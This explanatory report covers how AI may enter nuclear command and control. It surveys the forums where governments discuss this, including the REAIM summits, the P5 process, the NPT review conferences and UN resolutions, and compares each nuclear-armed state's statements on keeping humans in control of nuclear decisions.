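# International forums on AI in nuclear decision-making: REAIM, the P5 process and related talks, and what they have achieved

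## How AI enters nuclear decisions, and which forums discuss it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order to its forces. Militaries have automated parts of it since the Cold War. Since 2022, governments have discussed how far to use artificial intelligence (AI) in NC3. These discussions have taken place at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), meetings of five nuclear powers, the reviews of the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the UN General Assembly, and talks between national leaders. Most of the discussion concerns a promise of human control, meaning that people and not machines make the decision to use nuclear weapons, though states have never agreed on a definition of the term.

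Nine states have nuclear weapons. Five of them, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, make up the P5. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises these five as nuclear-weapon states because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The other four are India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not confirm its arsenal. An agreement that binds only the P5 does not cover these four states.

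These states also don't all mean the same thing by NC3. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that in China the term refers mainly to software for command and control, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure for monitoring, planning, deciding and directing forces. Two governments could therefore make the same promise about NC3 with different systems in mind.

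### From sensor to order

When a state is under attack, a nuclear decision goes through early warning, assessment, briefing, options, authorisation and transmission. The American process is the easiest to follow because the United States publishes far more about its system than China or India does (Saalman 2026, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*).

Early warning comes from infrared satellites that watch for missile launches and ground radars that track the missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems in the whole architecture. Computers already do much of the processing. Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the US Joint Staff, writes that AI could compare a new signal with records of past launches, and could bring in intelligence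 on how ready the adversary's forces are or where they are patrolling. His paper was written for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which came out of a roundtable in Washington. Saalman lists Chinese radars and early-warning platforms among the systems that seem to use AI for situational awareness. Much of her evidence comes from technical journals, the press and industry, so these uses are reported but not confirmed.

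Assessment means judging whether the signals amount to an attack. The American system uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, so that a fault in one kind of sensor is not mistaken for a missile. AI could combine their data faster, but analysts disagree about whether it would make false alarms more or less likely. Long thinks the added risk is probably modest compared with that of the semi-automated process already in use, though he gives no error rates for either. Su and colleagues are more worried. They cite a 1983 malfunction in the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system, which falsely reported incoming American missiles, and note that there have been too few nuclear crises to train a model on.

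Both can be right, because the tasks differ. A machine can learn what a missile launch looks like from the many launches observers have recorded, but it cannot learn in the same way what the start of a nuclear war looks like, because nobody has a data set of nuclear attacks. The opposite error is to miss a real attack, and Su and colleagues note that fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike can push a state towards more automation.

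If the warning holds up, the president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and the most senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They describe the possible attack and explain the options. AI could gather and summarise information for this briefing, or find answers that a staff officer would otherwise have to look up.

Most nuclear options are prepared in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can pick from existing war plans or, if there is time, ask US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, to draw up an alternative. AI already contributes indirectly to this planning. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning for the first pass over satellite images, because there are too many for people to look at, and Long notes that such images underlie much American targeting, both nuclear and conventional.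 He expects similar tools to help plan bomber routes and draw up new plans during a crisis. He adds that getting more options in less time has drawbacks if the person choosing among them cannot keep up.

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, traces this rule to a 1948 National Security Council decision. The president needs no one's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. He confirms his identity with codes unique to him and gives the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command. In China, authority rests with the Central Military Commission, and an analysis that Saalman cites concludes that its orders would most likely go directly to the launch units, bypassing the intermediate joint command.

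Transmission means sending the decision as coded messages to submarines, bombers and missile crews, by landline or several kinds of radio. AI could find a working route when an attack has knocked out part of the network. Long places this use at the safer end of his scale. The dangerous end includes software that would reassign weapons to targets during a nuclear strike, for instance when a missile fails at launch, even if it had to wait for presidential authorisation as a human operator would.

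Some uses, such as predicting which parts will fail or keeping cryptographic keys up to date, are not part of this sequence. They resemble civilian logistics, and Long sees little added risk in them.

### Decision support and launch authority

Any AI used before authorisation is decision support, meaning software that gathers, sorts or interprets information, or suggests options, for a person who decides. Launch authority is the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. A machine would have launch authority if it could give a valid order itself or release weapons without one.

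The closest historical parallel is Perimetr, a semi-automated Soviet system. Once someone had activated it and certain conditions were met, it would enable a launch with no further action by the leadership. Long attributes the system to Soviet politics. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike can name successors or delegate authority to commanders, but the Soviet Union had no clear line of succession and little trust between civilians and soldiers, so it relied on Perimetr instead. Long thinks a leader in a similar position today might find AI attractive for the same reason, although he says China and the United States have both rejected the idea.

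The boundary is clear at the extremes but much less so in between. Long illustrates this with the Black Book, a binder of reference material for a US president in a nuclear crisis. The same pages could be put on a tablet. Later versions could add, in turn, three-dimensional displays, links to other databases, software that predicts what information the president wants but cannot quite ask for, and finally software that recommends a course of action with its pros and cons. The president still gives the order in every version, but by the last one, software has selected both the information he sees and the action to recommend. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but is probably riskier than the one before.

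Experts disagree about how worrying this is. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people who sum up the American position as "no AI in NC3" are badly wrong. He wants AI throughout the warning and detection systems, with only the decision to use the weapons reserved for the president. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable were more worried, and thought that decision support alone could carry extreme risks. The federation's policy options include barriers against "function creep", so that a tool brought in for maintenance or monitoring cannot be used to advise on launches without new testing and authorisation.

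This matters for every text the forums have produced or attempted. A promise that covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons is the easiest to give, since hardly any government admits to wanting a machine to make that decision. Such a promise also leaves out nearly all the reported uses of AI.

### Why governments took this up

The shortage of time is an old problem. A long-range missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. If the president wants to fire before the warheads land, detection, the conference and the order must all happen in that time. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that this leaves the president less than 10 minutes to absorb the information and decide.

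AI could help here or make things worse. If it confirms or dismisses a warning sooner, the president has a few more minutes to decide. But the military may use those minutes to respond faster, which would leave him no better off. One panelist at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable argued that delay is itself valuable, because slow human channels give both sides a chance to step back. The 10-minute decision is also the worst case. Submarines would probably survive a first strike, bombers can leave their bases early, and a president may choose to wait. Some analysts see nothing inherently dangerous in keeping the option to respond promptly, as long as the president has others.

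Designers of new nuclear command and early-warning systems have to decide now what software will do in them, and their choices may last for decades. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernising American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. Some of the equipment the Pentagon is replacing dates from the 1970s, including the aircraft that serves as a flying command centre. China also appears to be adding new early-warning satellites and radars, according to outside analysts.

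Officials were slow to consider AI's role in nuclear decisions. In 2021, a US national commission on AI recommended limiting that role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire recalls in ChinaTalk that when he proposed a pledge that summer, people from the Defense Department thought it was weird. The 2022 US nuclear policy review nonetheless included a sentence on keeping a human "in the loop".

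New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, then expired in February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). Russian officials say the United States lacked interest in their September 2025 offer to extend the numerical limits. The US secretary of state has said that real arms control has to include China, and China answers that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals.

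New START's expiry made other measures matter more, although the treaty never dealt with AI and the discussions about AI began years before it expired. With no limits on the number of weapons, diplomats have turned to measures that the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) describes as less formal than arms control. These include crisis hotlines and notice of missile tests, and they aim to prevent a nuclear war by accident or misreading. A shared promise about human control would be a similar measure.

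### What a forum can produce

A national statement is a political commitment that binds only the government making it, and a later government can drop it without anyone else's consent. Two governments can also publish the same sentence after a meeting, as the United States and China did in 2024 on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, then the senior White House official for arms control, considers that sentence a win but told ChinaTalk that he "wouldn't call it an agreement".

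The REAIM summits and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, both use endorsed declarations. A host country or a small group usually drafts the text, and each government then says publicly whether it supports it. Endorsement creates no legal duty, but a government that endorses a declaration and then breaks its commitments may be embarrassed.

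A consensus document, such as the final document of an NPT review conference, needs every participating state to accept it, or at least not to object. The NPT document adds no new treaty obligation, but it carries political weight because the nuclear-weapon states and their critics have accepted the same words. However, a single state can block it, and reaching consensus can be slow. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the UN-linked expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which also works by consensus. In 2025, more than ten years after those talks started, states were still arguing over whether the word "lethal" belonged in the description of the weapons.

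A General Assembly resolution needs only a majority to pass. Drafts on disarmament go first to a vote in the First Committee, where all member states sit, and then to the full Assembly. Such resolutions are recommendations, so they do not legally bind even the states that vote for them. They can, however, direct the UN itself to act. A 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended.

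A treaty legally binds the states that join it, usually by ratification, which in the United States requires the consent of the Senate. It can include inspections, as New START did, but legal force does not guarantee that they happen. The pandemic halted New START's inspections in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but states are reluctant to show them the software in their command systems.

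The table lists the main official forums and the American declaration, which has its own group of endorsing states. Experts and former officials also hold unofficial dialogues, and ideas from these talks feed into several of the forums.

| Forum | First year | Who takes part | Decision rule | Main text on AI and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summits | 2023 | Governments, with companies, researchers and civil society | Each government chooses whether to endorse | Blueprint for Action, 2024 |
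| US Political Declaration | 2023 | Governments that endorse it | Each government chooses whether to endorse | The declaration itself, on military AI in general |
| P5 process | 2009 | China, France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | Consensus | No joint text on AI; joint statement on preventing nuclear war, January 2022 |
| NPT review conferences | 1975 | States that belong to the NPT; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined | Consensus | Drafts of the 2026 final document |
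| UN General Assembly and its First Committee | 1946 | All UN member states | Majority vote | Resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 |
| Talks among leaders | 2024 (first text on AI) | United States and China; Russia joined them in November 2026 | Every leader present must agree | US-Chinese sentence on human control, November 2024 |

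## What each nuclear-armed state has said about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly backed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet that the Washington-based Arms Control Association last reviewed in July 2026, compiles most of their statements and describes a "broad but loose consensus". The consensus is loose because the wording varies, with some governments promising only that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons and others extending the promise to the information that reaches this person.

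### The texts of 2022

The earliest statement in the factsheet is from the British government, which promised in its defence AI strategy of June 2022 that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it used AI in its strategic systems. It urged the other nuclear-weapon states to do the same. The word "political" presumably means that control rests with the government rather than the officer at the console. The government was also unusually open about the possibility that AI would be used in these systems.

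On 29 July 2022, Britain, France and the United States (the P3) issued a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, for that year's NPT review conference. They proposed nine items on risk reduction for the conference to endorse, though other states did not have to accept them. In the seventh, the three governments promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their sovereign decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

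The paper does not mention AI, and the promise would apply equally to a simple automatic switch. The three governments describe the promise as consistent with long-standing policy.

Two other items on the list relate to the same problem. The P3 say they continue to set up procedures that give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider what to do. This matters because a president who has two minutes to react to a machine's warning has control only in a formal sense. The P3 also promise to keep nuclear weapons under "persistent positive control" to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations.

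The paper's title refers to nuclear-weapon states in general, which would include China and Russia. But the P3 condemned Russia's war against Ukraine and its "reckless nuclear actions" in the opening paragraph, so Russia was never likely to sign.

The Biden administration published its Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy, in October 2022. In it, the administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons. This wording differs slightly from the P3 sentence, and the differences matter because later American texts have kept some of these words and dropped others.

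### What the words cover

Without agreed definitions, a reader has only the plain sense of the words to go on.

"Informing" is the broadest term. It covers early warning, assessment, the briefing and the options, since all of these shape what the president knows when he decides. A promise about informing therefore applies to the software that flags a possible launch as well as to the officer who tells the president about it.

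"Executing" covers the steps after the decision, in which staff confirm that the order is genuine, send it and fire the weapons. A state would break this part of the promise if it let software reassign weapons to new targets during a strike without a person approving the change. Using a semi-automated system like the Soviet Perimetr would probably break it too.

The decision to "terminate" nuclear use, meaning to stop it, gets less attention than the decision to "initiate" it. A president might want to call off the rest of a strike because the other side has offered a ceasefire, and a machine that kept firing would take that choice away. The promise also rules out software cancelling a strike on its own because it had classified the warning as false, since that would be a termination without a human in the loop.

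The P3 paper refers more broadly to decisions "concerning" nuclear use, which could include a decision not to use the weapons. It does not distinguish between decisions to start and to stop using them. It also calls these decisions "sovereign", presumably to make clear that each of the three governments takes them alone.

The promise covers only "critical" actions, and neither text lists them, so each government can decide for itself which actions count. Software that predicts when a radar part will fail is presumably not critical to informing the president. It is much harder to say whether a machine's first pass over satellite images is critical, since such images later feed into targeting.

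The term "in the loop" is hard to apply to information. The Pentagon adopted a definition for weapons in 2012, under which a human is in the loop if the system needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A human is only "on the loop" if the system does not wait for approval but the human can step in and stop it. This works well enough for firing a missile, but it is less clear what it means for a program that processes radar data, which does not engage any target. Read strictly, it would require an officer to check the raw data before anything went to the president, while a looser reading would only require an officer to see the program's output and pass it on.

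On either reading, the American pledge allows AI in early warning as long as people also take part. McGuire, the former White House official, can therefore want AI throughout the warning systems without contradicting it.

### The United States after 2022

Congress has put a narrower version into law. Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the annual defence policy law, makes it US policy that the military's use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. The principle covers carrying out the president's decisions but not the information they are based on. An administration can replace a posture review whenever it wants, but changing this law would take another act of Congress. The provision is still weaker than a ban, because it is a statement of policy that uses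 the word "should".

The drafts of the same law for fiscal year 2027 contain provisions on nuclear risk reduction. The provisions that the Congressional Research Service lists would require a Pentagon report and a briefing for the defence committees, but none deals with human control.

Until the spring of 2026, it was unclear whether the second Trump administration stood by the 2022 promise. In a study published that February, Saalman noted that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan put competitiveness ahead of regulation and that there had been no new posture review to settle the matter. There may not be one. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* ran the headline "US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review" and attributed the decision to the Pentagon's policy chief.

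In its May 2026 national report for that year's NPT review conference, the US administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases". The promise covers "informing and executing" the president's decisions to "initiate or terminate" nuclear use. The United States also told the conference that it had held a voluntary side event to discuss the report.

The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of the 2022 policy, and in substance it probably is, since all four key words are still there. However, the new version drops the phrase "all actions critical to" and adds "in all cases", and the wording alone does not settle whether this makes the policy stronger or weaker. It could be stronger, because it no longer exempts actions that someone considers non-critical. But the old sentence required a human for every critical action, and the new one might be satisfied by a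 single human somewhere in the process of informing the president.

Saalman points out that the United States promises "human control" for nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of force with conventional weapons. Some aircraft and missiles can carry either kind of warhead, and it is unclear which standard applies to their software before anyone has decided which kind they will carry.

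### Britain and France

Britain and France have added little to what they said in 2022, perhaps because they see no need to. Both endorsed the Blueprint for Action, the text of the 2024 REAIM summit in South Korea. It repeats the P3 wording almost exactly. France also cited the 2022 commitment in its national report before the 2026 review conference, in a section on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them.

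The UK government's *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference*, published on 26 February 2026, covers the steps Britain took under the NPT from 2022 to 2026. The Arms Control Association does not quote the report on human control, and the most recent British commitment in its factsheet is the endorsement of the Blueprint. Britain's own wording from June 2022, "human political control" at all times, differs in kind from the P3 sentence. It covers more than the moment of decision but does not specifically mention information.

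### What China and Russia did when the United States asked

By early 2024, the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep their nuclear weapons under human control, but China and Russia had made no matching promise. In May 2024, Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, said the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to total human control of its nuclear weapons. He added that it "would welcome a similar statement" from China and Russia, according to Asia Financial, and called such a statement an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour.

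The timing was poor because American and Chinese officials had not met on nuclear weapons since November 2023, and the State Department said that Beijing had since declined a follow-up meeting. In February 2024 China had urged the largest nuclear powers to make a different promise, a no-first-use treaty under which each would agree not to be the first to use nuclear weapons against the others. Such a treaty would govern when a state may use the weapons, whereas the American promise is about who makes the decision.

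On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and an official Chinese summary included the same point, as BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported. Their statement covers only the decision itself, not anything that comes before it. The Congressional Research Service wrote in November 2026 that it was unclear whether either country had taken any steps in line with the statement.

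China's most recent unilateral statement is a November 2025 white paper on arms control, which says that humans must bear "the ultimate responsibility" and keep "all relevant weapons systems" under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. The passage does not mention nuclear weapons. Saalman reads it as a return to the formulation China used at the UN in 2021, before the statement with Biden, and as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and may change.

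China's white paper on arms control uses general wording and does not repeat the specific sentence on nuclear weapons from 2024. It may be wrong to read much into the omission, since nuclear weapons are surely "relevant" in a paper on arms control and the general wording doesn't contradict the earlier sentence. China has not explained what it means by "human control".

In the same white paper, China describes its efforts to build up early warning, command and control, and rapid response. AI would be useful for all three, but the passage on human control does not cover the information such systems produce.

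Russia took longer to say anything specific. Its first relevant text was a comment on General Assembly resolution 79/239, which concerns AI in the military domain. Russia wrote that it considers human control over weapons and equipment with AI an important constraint, and that the human who decides to use force bears the responsibility for it. The comment was about weapons in general. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, published by War on the Rocks in December 2024, reported that not all nuclear-armed states had yet explicitly committed to human control over nuclear decisions.

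Russia made its statement on human control of nuclear weapons in the spring of 2026, almost two years after Dean's request, in its national report for the NPT review conference. Its delegation referred other states to this report on 29 April. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), from the newsletter Strategic Simplicity, quotes the passage in English. Russia restates that, under its doctrine, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It declares that it ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", including strict control by the top military and political leadership, and that technological progress will not change this.

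The newsletter describes the line as apparently new for Russia and encouraging, both because the alternative would be deeply troubling and because other NPT members want language on this. Brazil and two groups of states, the Non-Aligned Movement and the pro-disarmament New Agenda Coalition, had called for such language in their working papers. Russia had opposed a Mexican-sponsored resolution on the subject at the General Assembly in 2025, but the newsletter expresses hope that the new line might open the way to agreement. It also calls the earlier American, British, French and Chinese statements "similar", which is only partly true. Russia's phrase "in the field of nuclear weapons" covers more than the decision to use them, and might include early warning. But Russia does not mention information, and "decisive" human involvement leaves room for machines in any role that is not decisive.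 The translations also differ, since the newsletter has "strict control" by the leadership, while the Arms Control Association, using a machine translation, has "strict oversight", usually a weaker term.

### How Russia understands human control

Russia returned to the subject in June 2026, in a working paper on how the UN should discuss military AI. The Russian Federation (2026) says that each state decides for itself what form human control takes, and that this need not be direct control. Its examples include making a system more reliable, restricting the types of target it may attack, and limiting how long, how widely and on what scale it operates. It also lists testing the system in real conditions, allowing only trained operators to use it, intervening in time and switching it off, and supervising its manufacture and disposal.

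On this view, a weapon that selects targets without human approval can still be under human control as long as people set its limits beforehand, but it would not meet the Pentagon's definition of a human in the loop. The two governments could therefore both promise human control and mean quite different arrangements.

It is uncertain how far this applies to nuclear weapons. Russia does not mention them in the working paper, and it uses different terms in its national report, "involvement" and "judgment". Russia does not say in either text whether limits set in advance would count as decisive human involvement in a nuclear launch.

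Russia also objects to most of the vocabulary that other states use. In its comment on resolution 79/239, it opposed including "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement" in international agreements, on the grounds that international law does not clearly define these terms. In the 2026 paper, it makes the same complaint about "reliability, explainability and traceability", which it calls subjective. Yet Russia itself lists greater reliability as a way of keeping control.

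Russia would answer that a state may use such methods at home without letting other states judge it by them. It asks who would decide, and by what criteria, that one state's use of AI is "responsible" and another's is not, and it suspects that a group of leading countries wants to write rules that suit only themselves. It wants states to agree on basic terms, including the definition of AI, before they discuss restrictions.

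### India and Pakistan

India said almost nothing about human control of nuclear weapons until 2026. In a study from that February, Saalman found Indian officials reluctant to discuss nuclear uses of AI, let alone make commitments about them. The same month, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control".

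India made its latest statement on 19 October 2026, in the UN General Assembly's First Committee. Manish Tewari, a member of parliament who spoke for India, acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions". He added that, as a matter of principle, "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". The News India Times (2026) report on the speech also says that India called for "human-in-the-loop" control, but that phrase does not appear in its direct quotations from Tewari.

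Misri's wording was stronger than Tewari's. He said that "decisions", which could include moving weapons or putting them on alert, "will" remain under human control. Tewari spoke only of the decision to use the weapons and said what "should" happen. The difference may only reflect different speechwriters. Neither mentioned the information on which such decisions would be based.

Like China, India connects the subject to older promises. Tewari repeated India's policy of no first use and said India was prepared to make it a multilateral legal arrangement. Since 1998, India has also put forward a UN resolution that criticises keeping nuclear weapons ready to fire at short notice. This is relevant to human control because people have more time to notice a mistake if a weapon takes longer to launch.

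In its reply under resolution 79/239, Pakistan noted that some states had committed to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and called this "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". The Arms Control Association counts this as a statement similar to those of the P5, but Pakistan attributes the commitment to other states and does not say what it will do with its own weapons. It is also unclear whether Pakistan was including itself among the "nuclear-weapon states", since the NPT uses that term for the P5. Pakistan also used the phrase "meaningful human control", which Russia wants to keep out of international agreements.

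Pakistan's clearer commitment is its endorsement of the 2024 Blueprint, which repeats the P3 wording. By endorsing it, Pakistan has publicly supported human involvement in informing nuclear decisions as well as in making them. It is the only state outside the NPT in the association's factsheet to have done so.

### Israel and North Korea

The factsheet has no entry for Israel or North Korea, and neither is known to have made a public statement on human control over nuclear weapons. Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, which makes a statement about who would control their use unlikely. North Korea has rejected negotiations on its arsenal since talks broke down in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. The lack of statements does not show that either state would let a machine decide to launch, but it means their positions cannot be compared with those of the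 other nuclear-armed states.

### How the promises compare

Only the P3 (the United States, Britain and France) have promised in their own words to keep people involved in informing nuclear decisions. The sentence China agreed with the United States and India's statement of October 2026 cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The latest Russian and Chinese texts are broader but vaguer.

One reason may be that governments want to use AI in the part of the process that the narrower promises leave out. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, reported on confidential dialogues among experts from the P5 countries, organised by the European Leadership Network with State Department funding. She found that all five states saw value in AI for situational awareness, early detection of threats and decision support. They also all accepted the principle of keeping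 humans in the loop, but she could not tell how far they agreed on what it meant.

As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle of human control into practice. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in November 2026, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) mentions no pledge on human control in its account of their declaration.

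| State | Latest text found | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National report to the NPT review conference | May 2026 | The decision to start or stop nuclear use, the information behind it and its execution |
| United Kingdom | Endorsement of the REAIM Blueprint for Action | 2024 | The decision, the information behind it and its execution |
| France | National report to the NPT review conference, recalling the 2022 P3 paper | Before the conference opened in April 2026 | The decision, the information behind it and its execution |
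| Russia | National report to the NPT review conference | Spring 2026 | Human involvement "in the field of nuclear weapons"; information not mentioned |
| China | White paper on arms control | November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems"; the 2024 sentence with the United States covers only the decision |
| India | Statement in the First Committee | 19 October 2026 | Only the decision |
| Pakistan | Reply under General Assembly resolution 79/239 | 2024–25 | Only the decision; the Blueprint, which Pakistan endorsed in 2024, also covers information |
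| Israel | None found | – | – |
| North Korea | None found | – | – |

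## The REAIM summits in The Hague and Seoul, and the US declaration of 2023

In 2022, only Britain, France and the United States had promised to keep people involved in "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The United States put this commitment in its own declaration in 2023, then removed it. In September 2024, 61 governments endorsed almost the same wording at the REAIM summit in Seoul. REAIM was an unlikely forum for this commitment because its summits grew out of a debate about a different kind of weapon.

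### How REAIM works

That debate was about autonomous weapons, which can pick and attack targets without human intervention. A 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament called on the government to work on a treaty regulating them. DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traces the first summit to that motion.

A treaty was unlikely at the time. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law, a clear majority of states in the UN-linked expert group on autonomous weapons wanted binding rules. The United States and others opposed them, and because the group works by consensus, its results had been modest for years.

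The Dutch parliament had asked for work on a treaty. Instead, the Netherlands and South Korea invited governments to discuss military AI as a whole, including logistics, intelligence and planning, and to support a text with no legal force. In the *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (2023), the Dutch foreign minister said that this was "essentially something different" from traditional arms control and had more to do with managing risks. It was much less ambitious than what parliament had requested, but probably the only version that the major military powers would attend.

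*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, calls REAIM an initiative by middle powers, whose leadership could keep it going without the largest states. Its founders, the Netherlands and South Korea, have no nuclear weapons of their own. A host government organises each summit with a few partners. The two founders co-hosted the first in The Hague. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. Spain hosted the third in 2026.

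The organisers can also exclude governments, and they did not invite Russia to The Hague. The journal article gives no reason, but the summit opened almost a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The UN General Assembly and the NPT conferences cannot exclude Russia in this way. Russia's absence probably made it easier to agree on a text, but a government with one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals had no part in it.

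Private participants face much looser entry requirements. Experts and other interested people could register online for the first summit, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Registration now open for REAIM Summit 2023* (2022). About 2,000 people from 100 countries came. The programme included ministers' meetings, around 35 smaller sessions, 20 AI demonstrations, an academic forum and a student hub. In the video accompanying the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023*, speakers disagree about how much risk to accept. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy in London, points out that civilians try to minimise risk while war requires people to take some. Jörg Vollmer, a retired general who advises a German research institute, wants to learn how AI can help but says "never, ever hand it over".

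Companies attend the summits partly to sell their products. In Seoul, South Korean firms promoted theirs to foreign visitors at an exhibition in a hotel lobby, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Engineers and academics also ran a session on what policymakers need to know about AI. It is hard to tell how much of this affects the final text, because neither host's account of its summit explains who wrote the first draft or how other governments could change it.

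In the last stage, ministers hold a round table, the organisers present the text at the end of the summit, and each government decides whether to endorse it. Governments can also endorse it later, which is one reason the reported totals vary.

Companies, universities and advocacy groups can back the texts too. The Hague text ends with an invitation for "all stakeholders worldwide" to join. In Seoul, the drafters invited states to "join" the text and everyone else to "support and associate with" it. The totals for both summits count only governments.

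### The Hague, February 2023

The first summit took place on 15 and 16 February 2023 and ended with a 25-point text, the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023). The first 16 points are mostly statements of what the endorsers acknowledge about military AI. The other nine are largely invitations, such as for states to write national strategies and for companies to share good practice, within the limits of national security and trade secrets.

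Most of the points are general, but some are frank. The endorsers admit that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what will follow from using AI across their armed forces. They also say that adopting AI too late may put a military at a disadvantage, while adopting it too early, without enough testing, may cause accidental harm. This leaves each government free to decide which danger is greater.

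The Call to Action does not mention nuclear weapons. The closest it comes is a reference in the preamble to "the risk of unintended escalation". Governments could apply some of its points to nuclear decisions. For example, the endorsers stress the need for human oversight of AI while "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". Such constraints would clearly affect a president with less than ten minutes to judge a missile warning.

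The main commitment on human involvement is also weaker than a commitment to human control. Endorsers "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" when they use AI in military decisions. But a commander can be accountable for what a machine did without having had any real chance to stop it. Such accountability is useful for courts and military discipline, but it would come too late in a nuclear war.

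Hoekstra announced in his closing speech that more than 60 countries had endorsed the text, while RSIS puts the number at more than 50. The American Journal of International Law's count of 57 is the most reliable because it is based on the Dutch government's published list of endorsing countries and territories, dated five days after the summit. Another 20 countries that attended had not signed by the closing day, for reasons that Courthouse News called unclear.

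China endorsed the Call to Action, and Courthouse News listed it as a signatory that day, along with the United States and the Netherlands. According to the journal, every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia supported the text, so four of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states endorsed it. This required little of them on nuclear matters, because the text contains nothing about nuclear weapons.

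India's choice is less clear. RSIS records the choices of China and the United States but does not mention India. The reluctance Saalman later found among Indian officials is weak evidence of India's choice, because it concerned nuclear uses of AI, which the Call to Action leaves out.

The summit also produced a plan for a Global Commission of experts to examine the questions that the governments had left open. The commission delivered its report in September 2025, in time for the third summit.

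### The first American declaration

On the closing day in The Hague, the US State Department released its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It was more specific than the Call to Action and drew on the Defense Department's existing rules. The department had adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020 and revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, a few weeks before the summit. Bonnie Jenkins, a senior State Department official, described the American approach to the delegates as "responsible speed", meaning that the military should get the benefits of AI while using it safely and lawfully.

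The declaration was also an alternative to a treaty. Michael Depp, then a researcher at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes it as an attempt to set the tone of the debate when many states were calling for international regulation. He adds in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) that the first version mostly restated existing American policy.

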